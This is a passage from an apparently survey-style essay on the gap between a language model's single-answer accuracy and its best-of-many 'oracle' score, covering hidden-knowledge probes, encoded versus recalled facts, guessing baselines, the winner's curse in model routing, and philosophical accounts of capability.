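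The full study tested instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 test questions each. The questions asked whom a person had married, which company made a product, who wrote a book, or which label represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four topics because the answers are specific and hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and had another language model mark them against the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it.

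The probe gave a higher average K than the best external function in all 12 combinations of model and topic. The relative difference averaged 40 percent (for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50). It was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama.

The test handicaps one of the external functions, because the wrong answers are ones the model wrote, and a correct answer it never wrote will almost always have a lower probability. This can't explain the 40 percent, though, because the best external function in every case was P(True), which does not measure how likely the model is to write an answer. A more serious concern is that the probe was trained on marked answers to 2,000 questions while P(True) had no training, which may account for part of the difference. There are also doubts about how often a probe finds anything that the output probabilities lack. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat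 Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that it mostly did not in small models checking logical conclusions.

### Correct answers that never appear in the samples

On 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Pass@k counts these questions as failures for any k up to 1,000. Yet when Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to these lists of samples, the probe sometimes ranked it above every wrong answer. This happened on 9 percent of all questions. The figure was 7.2 percent on a stricter count, which included only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

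Pass@k cannot detect these cases because it only checks answers the model has written. An oracle score based on samples can therefore underestimate what a model has stored, as well as overestimate it.

The probe may have put some of the 9 percent first by luck. If a model gives only five different wrong answers to a question, a random ranking will put the added answer first one time in six. A bias towards familiar answers is an unlikely explanation. The correct answers in the probe's training set were all greedy answers, and the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, so the probe could have learned only to detect probable answers. But with such a probe, an answer the model never writes would have ranked near the bottom.

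Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly, the probe 23.7 percent, and an oracle 44.3 percent. The probe thus closed 2.5 points of the 23-point gap between greedy decoding and the oracle. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's score to 32.0 percent, but this method is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

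Even the best evidence for hidden knowledge does not support reading the whole oracle gap as knowledge. On about a fifth of the questions, the model wrote a correct answer at least once, but the probe still chose a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing on these questions. The oracle gap includes them, but it excludes questions on which the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model never wrote.

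### Encoded facts and recalled facts

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which the companies behind the largest models do not provide. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a test that uses only written answers. As the title suggests, a model may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. Both errors lower a benchmark score equally, but they call for different remedies. More training data or a larger model may help with missing facts, while changing the later stages of training or the way the model answers may work better for facts it can't retrieve.

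The test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To check whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and have it continue. In a second version, the text ends with a question about the bassist's name. They expect a model that learned the fact from this article, or one like it, to reproduce it most easily when given the same surrounding text.

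Four questions, asked without the article, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask for the bassist, in formal and in everyday wording. The other two reverse this by naming Paterson and asking for the band.

The model answers each item eight times at temperature 1, and an automatic grader marks the answers. The model passes an item if more than half of the answers marked right or wrong are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests with the article, and as known if it passes all four questions without the article. Each model takes the four questions twice, once answering directly and once after thinking, or writing out intermediate reasoning. Facts fall into four main classes: not encoded, encoded but not recalled even with thinking, recalled only with thinking, and recalled directly.

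This classification credits a model with a fact if one of two attempts succeeds, so it might count lucky guesses as stored knowledge. The majority rule guards well against random luck. A model with a 10 percent chance of guessing the right name each time will get at least one of eight answers right 57 percent of the time, but five or more only about once in 2,300 cases. Calderon and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds, up to 0.99, which in effect requires every marked answer to be right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts.

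Repeating the question does not rule out an educated guess, though. If the article makes one name far more plausible than the others, a model that has never encountered the fact may give that name all eight times. The articles are about 100 words long and were written by people who knew the answer, so they may contain useful hints. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting answers that are hard to guess from the text and by turning thinking off in the encoding tests, which makes it harder to work the answer out. They did not measure how often a model would pass with facts it could not have stored, such as events after its training data ended, so we don't know how many of the encoded facts are educated guesses. Gemma3-1B, the smallest model in the study, passed an encoding test on only 14 percent of the facts. This roughly indicates that the articles don't reveal most answers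 to a weak model, but a stronger one would pick up more hints.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models: four from Google's Gemini family, five GPT models from OpenAI and four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. The table shows the share of facts in each class for six of them. It leaves out facts that were not encoded but that the model answered correctly with thinking, which made up at most 1 percent of the facts for any of the six.

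| Model | Not encoded (%) | Encoded, not recalled (%) | Recalled only with thinking (%) | Recalled directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but did not directly recall 26 to 34 percent, and they failed to recall 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing the size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of missing facts from 85 to 23 percent, while the share of encoded facts that the model could not recall rose from 13 to 32 percent. Larger models store many more facts, and a larger share of their remaining errors comes from failed recall.

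Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how they are defined. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but as knowing it only if it passes four of four. A model that passed each item independently with a probability of 90 percent would encode 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent. Real results are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller. A fairer comparison leaves out the reversed questions, because the two remaining questions have the same answer as the encoding tests. GPT-5, without thinking, passed both for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded. So for about one encoded fact in six, it could produce the answer with the article in front of it but not reliably without it.

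These are the latest figures available. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary from August 2026, reports the same results for the same 13 models. Stronger models have appeared since, and how they divide between the classes is unknown.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

If failures of recall were random, they would fall evenly across the facts. Calderon and colleagues found that they were concentrated in two places.

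Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, taken from the most-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a difference of 21 points. They conclude that the strongest models store most rare facts but have trouble retrieving them, whereas other researchers have usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. Educated guesses would weaken this conclusion more than their other findings, because a model that used hints in the article to pass the encoding tests on rare facts it had never stored would also show high encoding and low recall.

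The other is reversed questions. A model that can name the place where Oasis played their first show may be unable to name the band that played its first show there, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 directly recalled the answers to 82.9 percent of the ordinary questions and 74 percent of the reversed ones. In a multiple-choice format, reversed questions were easier than ordinary ones for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions but can follow it more easily in one. However, multiple choice is an easier test because a model can get the right answer by ruling out the others. Li and colleagues leave this kind of recognition out of their oracle score.

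### What brings a fact out

The most direct way to show that a model has stored a fact is to get the model to produce it without any new information, and thinking comes close to this. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with less than 20 percent of the facts that were not encoded. This supports the classification, since a fact's result on the encoding tests predicted whether thinking would help. The gains were also larger where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

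More varied answers could produce a similar gain without better recall, because a model that tries more names will hit the right one more often. Calderon and colleagues checked for this by looking at how consistent the answers were. The models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently when thinking, which greater variety can't explain. But the three larger Gemma 3 models, which have no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became more likely to get at least one of eight answers right and less likely to get nearly all of them right. For these models, a rise in pass@k may reflect little more than a wider spread of guesses.

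In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps with questions that involve no reasoning. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from models whose thinking can be switched on and off. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, about 90 percent of which need only a single fact, thinking nearly doubled pass@k for the open model Qwen3-32B at some values of k.

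In one experiment, they replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy with a single answer rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, probably because the network does more computation when it has more text to process. But on SimpleQA-Verified, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

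Meaningless filler cannot contain the answer or a hint about it, and it improves results even when the model gives only one answer per question, with no judge to pick the best of several. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence than a high oracle score for the claim that a model can hold an answer and fail to give it. This evidence applies only to some of the questions, since the model still got nearly three quarters of SimpleQA-Verified wrong with the filler.

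Real thinking helped more than filler. To find out why, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Giving the model this short list with thinking switched off recovered most of the gain in pass@k. Recalling related facts seems to make the answer easier to retrieve, much as people remember a name by thinking of the place where they heard it. Training may strengthen this effect. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not do their best reasoning for recall by default, and that rewarding correct answers can improve it.

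The same process can also lead a model away from the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts a model recalled while thinking, and found that the final answer was much more likely to be wrong when some of those facts were false.

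## The view that the gap comes from choosing with the answer key

A program that answers at random has no hidden knowledge, but it can still have a large oracle gap. It scores at chance with one try per question, but its score climbs towards 100 percent with many tries and a judge who uses the answer key to pick the best one. Researchers who doubt that the gap reflects latent ability suspect that much of it arises this way in real language models too. On their view, the answer key supplies the information that separates the right answer from the wrong ones, and the model need not have any of it.

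### What guessing alone would score

Let g be the probability that one guess is right. A guess is then wrong with probability 1 − g, and K independent guesses are all wrong with probability (1 − g)^K. The judge finds a right answer in every other case, so a pure guesser has an expected oracle score of

1 − (1 − g)^K

On a four-option test, the chance g that a random guess is correct is 25 percent, so eight guesses give an oracle score of about 90 percent. If g is only 5 percent, 64 guesses give about 96 percent.

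| Chance that one guess is right (%) | Oracle score, K = 8 (%) | K = 64 (%) | K = 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 5 | 34 | 96 | over 99.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 47 | over 99.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 6 | 63 |

In Li and colleagues' tests, eight samples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 84 to 92.7 percent on ARC-Challenge, where nearly every question has four options. If the model had known the answers to 84 percent of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, eight tries would have raised its score to about 98 percent. The actual gain of 8.7 points is smaller than the 14 points expected from guessing, probably because the model often repeats the same wrong option. A gap of this size on this test is therefore no evidence of hidden knowledge.

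The same model's gap on GSM8K, where its score rose from 13.3 percent to 44.7 percent with eight samples, is harder to explain by guessing. Each guess would need about a 5.5 percent chance of being right on the questions the model had missed to produce that rise. GSM8K answers are numbers ranging from single digits into the thousands, so blind guessing would probably do worse, although guesses based on the numbers in the question might come closer.

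### Tries that resemble one another

The formula assumes that all questions are equally easy to guess. Suppose that a model's samples are right 10 percent of the time on average. If the rate is 10 percent on every question, eight tries give an oracle score of 57 percent. If the rate is 20 percent on half of the questions and zero on the others, eight tries give 42 percent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, any variation between questions makes the oracle score lower than the formula predicts. A baseline that uses only the average guess rate is therefore an upper limit on the oracle score that guessing can produce.

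It is tempting to correct for this by putting a smaller K into the formula. Statisticians have a standard way of converting n similar observations into a smaller number of independent ones,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same question. Bay and Yearick use it only to describe how precisely the samples measure an average. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows why it does not work for oracle scores. With an average success rate of 10 percent and ρ = 0.1, 64 tries count as about nine independent ones, and the formula gives 60 percent. But very different sets of questions fit these two numbers. If about 47 percent of the questions are impossible and the model has a 19 percent chance on each of the others, the oracle score can never exceed 53 percent. If the success rates instead follow a smooth curve with few questions at exactly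 zero, it reaches about 86 percent after 64 tries and keeps rising towards 100. A researcher who wants an accurate baseline therefore needs success rates for individual questions.

Drafts from a single generation also produce fewer lucky hits because they closely resemble each other. If 64 drafts of a response to a four-option question contain only two different answers, a model that is guessing has a 50 percent chance of being right at some step, whereas 64 independent guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. Lucky guesses should therefore raise an ever-pass rate over 64 drafts less than they raise pass@64 on the same questions. The same applies to answers that researchers force at short intervals from one line of reasoning.

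### Answers that are easy to guess

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to get right by guessing, so some researchers leave them out. To keep the model from guessing the answers over repeated samples, *ProxyThinker* (2025), a study of visual reasoning, removed every multiple-choice problem and computed pass@k on the remaining 114 mathematics problems.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes keeping the questions but merging their options. For example, five questions with four options each would share a pool of 20, which lowers the chance of guessing right from 25 to 5 percent. With eight tries, a guesser's oracle score would fall from 90 to 34 percent. A model that recognises the right answer would score the same, as long as no other option in the pool also answers the question. But a model that picked the least implausible of the four original options may now prefer one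 of the 16 new ones.

Programs are at the other extreme, because it is almost impossible to write a working one by chance. Blind guessing therefore cannot explain the 40-point gap that Chen and colleagues found between one sample and 100 for Codex-S, even if weak unit tests let a few faulty programs through. Short numeric answers lie in between, and their guess rate depends on how often the same numbers come up.

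### A guesser that never reads the question

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Keep Guessing?* for MATH, a set of competition problems. Their guesser ranks the answers to the dataset's training problems by frequency, starting with 2, 1, 3, 6 and 5, and gives the first k as its guesses for every test problem, without using the problem's text. They compared its score with the pass@k of 12 open models on 128 test problems.

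With k = 1,000, the list contained the right answer to 73 percent of the problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the strongest model, reached 97 percent with 1,000 samples. All eight models in the older Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scored below the list. Counting upwards from 1 worked about as well as the list for the first hundred guesses or so.

This changes how to interpret a 2024 result from Brown and colleagues, in which Pythia-160M solved 0.27 percent of MATH problems with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. The list solves more problems with 1,000 guesses, so the increase is weaker evidence of hidden ability in this very small model than it seems. Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found wrong reasoning in nine.

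They suggest reporting how much of the room above the guesser a model fills:

(model's score − guesser's score) / (1 − guesser's score)

For Llama-3-70B-Instruct at k = 1,000, this is (0.97 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.89. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which reached 94 percent, it is about 0.78. The Pythia models have negative values.

Yona and colleagues also took ten samples from each model and filled the other 990 places from the list. This gave 91 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model and 87 percent for the smaller one. The last 990 samples therefore added only 6 or 7 points more than the same number of guesses from the list. They conclude that a model that has learned an answer gives it within a few samples, and that otherwise it can do little better than guess.

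The guesser has an unfair advantage, though, because it gives 1,000 different answers, while a model repeats itself and may produce far fewer. A high score for the list also doesn't mean that a model guessed the answers to the same problems, since a strong model can properly solve a problem whose answer happens to be 2. The comparison casts doubt on the scores of weak models given hundreds of tries, but much less on those of strong models given eight or ten, because a list that short covers far fewer problems.

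On the factual questions in EntityQuestions, the guesser used a separate list for each kind of question. With enough tries, it beat all four models tested, including Gemini-1.5-Pro. It did best on questions with few possible answers, such as a footballer's position, for which the training data has only 52 different answers. The models did better than the guesser on questions about people's children, for which there are 9,608. It therefore matters a good deal that Gekhman and colleagues chose hard-to-guess topics for their study of hidden knowledge.

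### Random paths through the layers

Gains in accuracy are also hard to interpret when the candidates come from altered versions of a network. For example, researchers have searched for the best path through a model's layers for each question by choosing which layers run. If the search makes the model more accurate, it may have found a better way to use the same weights, but the gain may also come from the extra tries, since each path gives the model another attempt at the question.

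To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues compared structured searches with randomly chosen paths. A structured search, such as tree search or hill climbing, uses the results of earlier paths to decide which to try next. Both methods used the same questions, scoring rule and number of paths. Random paths had an oracle score at least as high as structured search in all 43 combinations of model and task, after excluding three in which the output format had broken down. The gain therefore came from trying many varied paths, and the structured searches were no better than chance at finding useful ones.

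With 200 random paths, Llama-3.2-3B reached an oracle score of 100 percent on ARC-Challenge, but 200 independent guesses at each question on a four-option test would reach the same score.

Without the answer key, the gain disappeared. On ARC-Challenge, a majority vote over 16 random paths scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model, and a trained router that picked one path in advance scored 0.1 points above it. Li and colleagues then tried six selectors that did not use the key on 32 paths and measured how much of the gap between the ordinary output and the oracle each one closed. Five had a negative median, so they typically made the output worse. The sixth closed 2.2 percent of the gap.

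The pattern was similar, though less extreme, with eight ordinary samples per question. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the output score and the oracle score a majority vote closed.

| Model | Benchmark | Output score (%) | Majority vote of 8 (%) | Oracle score, K = 8 (%) | Oracle minus vote (points) | Gap recovered by vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 13.3 | 18.7 | 44.7 | 26.0 | 17 |
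| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 12.7 | 15.3 | 40.0 | 24.7 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 22.7 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 | −22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K | 32.7 | 32.7 | 35.3 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Challenge | 84.0 | 86.0 | 92.7 | 6.7 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 90.7 | 93.3 | 96.0 | 2.7 | 49 |

The percentages in the last column are rough, because with 150 questions the 49 percent for Qwen2.5-7B is only four questions out of eight. The large remaining gaps on GSM8K mean that many of the right answers appeared in only a minority of the samples. Drawing more samples would not help the vote on these questions because, as Bay and Yearick explain, it would only make the vote settle more firmly on the model's most common answer.

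These results fit the idea that the judge is picking out lucky guesses, but they don't prove it. A right answer can be in the minority because the model guessed it or because the model solved the problem properly only once in eight tries. The random paths are a fair baseline for the structured searches, but they still run the model's own trained layers on the question, so they are not a baseline for a model with no knowledge.

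### Picking the luckiest of several models

Luck can also raise the score when the judge chooses among models instead of answers. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, studied a simple version of this, in which a researcher tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score. They argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the expected score is 50 percent for a single guesser and 57.5 percent for the best of ten. In their experiments with 200 prompts, 56 of the 255 results that beat ordinary chance did not beat the best of 200 guessers.

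This judge chooses only once for the whole test. An oracle that could pick a different guesser for each of the 100 questions would score 99.9 percent with the same ten guessers.

The same problem arises when the oracle picks the model with the best measured success rate on each question. Some models have the highest measured rate only because they were lucky in the test, so the oracle's score is too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the value. Suppose five models each have a 5 percent chance of solving a problem, and a researcher takes 16 answers from each. Each model has a 19 percent chance of getting at least two right, which would put its measured success rate above 10 percent. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 65 percent.

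Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems. They changed only the seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training, so the five models should have been nearly identical. Each model then answered each of 240 new problems 16 times. A model covered a problem if at least 10 percent of its answers were right, meaning at least two of the 16. An oracle that picked the best model for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single model, as if the five had learned to solve different problems.

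To find out how much of this was luck, they reshuffled the results. For each problem, they pooled the 80 outcomes, each marked right or wrong, and dealt them at random into five groups of 16, which stand for five imaginary models that are equally good at that problem. In one example, 10 of the 80 answers were right and one model had given four of them. About half of all random deals also give some group four or more, so the model's four right answers need not reflect a special strength. They did this for all 240 problems, recalculated the oracle gap, and repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times.

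The reshuffled results had an average gap of 9.6 points, even though they were constructed so that no imaginary model was better than another at any problem. The observed gap was only 1.7 points higher, and about 7 percent of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large. A second version of the test, which also kept each model's total number of right answers to allow for one model being better overall, gave nearly the same result.

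Cakiroglu and colleagues also used eight of each model's answers to pick the best model for each problem and the best single model overall, then scored both choices on the other eight. A model that leads by luck on the first eight will usually lose its lead on the second. A gap of 2.0 points remained between the two choices. They repeated the tests with 64 new answers per model.

| Measure | 16 answers per model (points) | 64 answers per model (points) |
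|---|---|---|
| Estimated oracle gap | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| Average gap after reshuffling | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| Gap when choosing on one half and scoring on the other | 2.0 | 0.3 |

The gap fell by about half when the number of answers quadrupled, which is what one would expect of noise. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, derive an approximate formula for the error in an oracle's average accuracy when the models are equally good:

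error ≈ σ × √(2 × ln L / G)

Here L is the number of models, G is the number of answers from each, and σ measures how much single results vary. Quadrupling G halves the error, and adding models increases it. The formula does not strictly apply to a measure with a 10 percent cut-off, but the pattern is the same.

The tests can easily miss a small real gap. In simulations with 16 answers per model, each reshuffling test detected a true gap of about 5 points only half the time, and almost never detected one of about 2 points. With 64 answers, the detection rates were 90 and 15 percent. Subtracting the reshuffled average from the estimate does not give the true gap either. In another set of simulations with 16 answers, this recovered only 14 to 35 percent of true gaps of 2 points or more. The split-half method can also underestimate the gap, because eight answers are a poor guide to which model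 is best. The test results are therefore consistent with a real difference of a few points between the five models, but not with much of the original 11.3 points being real.

### Gaps that remain after correction

Noise explains much less when the models really differ. Fowler and colleagues, most of whom work at the model-routing company Martian, collected ten answers to each question from each of 21 models across 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4 percent. An oracle that picked the best model for each question averaged 89.4 percent, or 88.8 percent after correction for the winner's curse. The correction is uncertain because it extrapolates from only ten answers per model, and their simulations suggest that the simple rule for how the error shrinks needs about 50 answers per model. But the correction would have to be too small by a factor of ten to remove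 the gap.

A simpler check gives a similar result. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first marked each of nine models right or wrong from one answer per question, which gave an oracle score of 82.7 percent. When they took ten answers per question and counted a model as right only if most were right, the oracle score fell by just one point, to 81.7 percent. The best router, a program that reads each question and decides which model should answer it, scored 68.4 percent.

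How much of the gap remains on fresh data depends on the candidates. *VidRouteBench* (2026) chose the best video-generation setting for each prompt on one run and scored that choice on another, and 47 percent of the gap remained. The same method showed almost no predictable specialisation among twelve closed models on another benchmark.

Cakiroglu and colleagues checked that their tests could detect real specialists. In one control, they altered the stored results so that each of the five models did better on a certain kind of problem, moving up to two right answers per problem to that model. Both reshuffling tests detected the change. The oracle gap in the altered results was 14.6 points, and a router trained on other problems recovered 7.9 of those points without using the answer key.

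They also created specialists by training models longer on different datasets. Two of these had an oracle gap of 5.4 points, compared with averages of 3.2 and 2.8 in the two reshuffling tests, and none of the 2,000 reshuffles in either test matched it. Routers gained nothing from this difference at the 10 percent cut-off. With a much stricter cut-off and four such models, one router gained 3.8 points, but this was the only clearly positive result among 36 comparisons and may be luck.

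A gap that survives a test on fresh answers is reproducible, but it doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge. If a model picks option B whenever it is unsure, it will be right on about a quarter of the four-option questions it is unsure of, and on the same ones at every attempt. Other models may prefer A, C or D. An oracle that chooses among them will nearly always find one whose preferred option is correct, and neither reshuffling nor new samples will remove that advantage. For example, Fowler and colleagues report that a perfect judge with one answer from each of their 21 models would score 100 percent on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test. The same judge would score 99.8 percent with answers from 21 random guessers.

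Success on new questions is better evidence, because a router cannot learn which habit will happen to produce the right answer to a question it has never seen. Most real routers do poorly by this standard. The best of the 21 routing methods that Lu and colleagues tested scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle on five benchmarks. Eight routers gained an average of only 1.24 points in accuracy from more than ten times as much training data, larger networks for processing the questions, and fuller training.

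But a router's failure does not prove that the gap is luck. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) points out that the failure is evidence only against the information and learning methods that the researchers tried. The training data may also be too noisy. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that, for agents that carry out tasks on websites, a router has the most to learn from tasks where the available modes disagree, but the results on those tasks often change when the same agent runs again. Lu and colleagues suspect that the question alone contains too little information to predict which model will answer it correctly, and that a router may need to see part of each model's answer before choosing.

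## The view that choosing the right answer is part of the ability

Suppose a model tries a competition problem eight times. One attempt reaches the right answer through valid reasoning rather than a lucky guess, and the other seven contain mistakes and reach wrong answers. Someone who reads all eight attempts without the answer key still doesn't know which one to believe. If the model can't tell either, it is odd to say that the model has solved the problem. On this view, telling the right answer from the wrong ones is part of solving a problem, and an oracle score credits the model with work that the judge did.

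### Ability, luck and control

Philosophers have long argued over whether getting something right shows that one can do it. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who has to pick the queen of diamonds from a face-down deck. The person has the causal ability to pick it, because nothing stops them from choosing that card, but lacks the epistemic ability, because they don't know which card it is. An oracle score measures something like causal ability, while the view in this section requires epistemic ability.

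In 1976, the philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote that he could not spell "seize". He never knew whether it was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed and was right half the time. Kenny concluded that guessing correctly does not amount to being able to spell the word. Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagrees. He imagines a child, Susie, who hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws, and argues that the natural answer for the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1 percent. If ability required control, the chance would have to be zero, because Susie certainly has no control over where the dart goes. He concludes that even a fluke shows that she was able to hit the bullseye on that occasion, though not that she can hit it in general.

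Even on this generous account, an oracle score is not the same as the ability to answer a question. Susie's 0.1 percent is her success rate for a single throw, which corresponds to a model's pass@1. With 1,000 throws, she would have a 63 percent chance of at least one bullseye, which corresponds to pass@1,000. Susie can see which dart hit the bullseye, but a model that writes 1,000 answers needs some way to find the right one.

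Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give an account of capability specific to machine learning. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it "tries", which does not require intentions. An output counts as an attempt at adding two numbers if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the output is correct but fails this test, because the model would also output 57 for 24 + 34.

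The requirement that a model succeed reliably supports the view that one good attempt in eight is not enough. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this requirement with UNIFORM, an imaginary model that picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of writing the right answer to any question, but almost every claim that it can do a task is false. They let the required reliability vary with the purpose, since a single success may be worrying if the task is to produce hate speech.

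However, their account does not require the model itself to choose the answer. They define the model as the function that turns a text into scores for the next token. They treat everything else, including the prompt and the sampling rule, as conditions of the test, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. If a majority vote over 32 samples reliably gave the right answer, they could credit the model with the ability even though a separate program counted the votes.

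A judge with the answer key can't count as another condition of this kind, because given enough tries it would make even UNIFORM reliable. The selected answers would also pass the test for trying, since they would change with the numbers in the question, but only because the judge had read the question. One therefore has to apply the test to the answers before the judge picks one. The account then supports the sceptics' view of oracle scores, but it still allows for selectors that work without the key.

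Machine learning researchers have not settled on one definition of capability either. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a much looser one, under which a model can add if any circuit inside it can perform addition, even if that circuit is never active.

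Two studies of model training use numerical thresholds that can lead to opposite conclusions about capability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) defines capability by whether a model can generate a correct answer, and in practice requires a success rate above a threshold of 0.1 to 1 percent. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a problem as out of the model's reach if the success rate is below about 2.3 percent, the highest rate still plausible after 128 failures in a row. To exclude lucky guesses, it counts a problem as feasible only if the rate is well above zero. A model that solves a problem in 0.5 percent of its samples could therefore count as capable under the first definition but not the second.

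### The output score as a product

The view has a simple arithmetical form. Suppose a selector picks one candidate from the pool for each of n questions. Let m be the number of questions with at least one correct candidate, and s the number on which the selector picks a correct one. The selector can only be right where a correct candidate exists, so s counts some of the same questions as m, and

s/n = (m/n) × (s/m)

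output score = oracle score × conversion rate

The identity is exact as long as the selector returns one of the candidates unchanged and the same grading rule applies to both scores. It fails if the selector writes a new answer, for example by combining several candidates, because that answer can be right when every candidate is wrong.

Two systems with the same output score can fail for very different reasons:

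| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle score (%) | 40 | 90 |
| Conversion rate (%) | 90 | 40 |
| Output score (%) | 36 | 36 |
| Output score with a perfect selector (%) | 40 | 90 |
| Output score if the oracle score rises by 10 points and conversion stays the same (%) | 45 | 40 |

System A rarely finds a right answer but nearly always selects it when it does, while System B usually finds a right answer but then selects a wrong one. B stands out under both of the first two views. Under one it has a lot of unused ability, and under the other it may be guessing. If selection is part of the ability, the two systems are equally good at answering questions, and the difference between them matters only for deciding what to fix.

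In practice, the conversion rate usually changes as the pool grows. Ma and colleagues measured this for their small-model system in *Correct but Unselectable*. On GSM8K, keeping 16 candidates instead of eight raised the oracle score from 63.9 to 82.5 percent but lowered the conversion rate from 56.8 to 40.0 percent. As a result, the system's output score fell from 36.3 to 33.0 percent.

### Correct answers in an unusable form

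Some conversion failures have little to do with judging whether an answer is right. Ma and colleagues found correct work that broke off before the final answer, numbers where the grader required a letter, and answers surrounded by leftover instructions. Their generator, Qwen3-1.7B, was limited to 128 tokens per candidate, which is very short for a worked solution and probably explains much of the unfinished work. The selector was a second copy of the model, trained on GSM8K to classify candidates as right or wrong.

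An added repair stage between the generator and the selector completes fragments, puts answers into the required format, and removes duplicates and stray text, without using the answer key. The generator and the selector stay the same, but completing the fragments takes four extra generations per question, so the repaired system uses more computation.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Oracle score (%) | Conversion rate (%) | Output score (%) |
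|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Original | 48.8 | 58.9 | 28.7 |
| GSM8K | Repaired | 63.9 | 56.8 | 36.3 |
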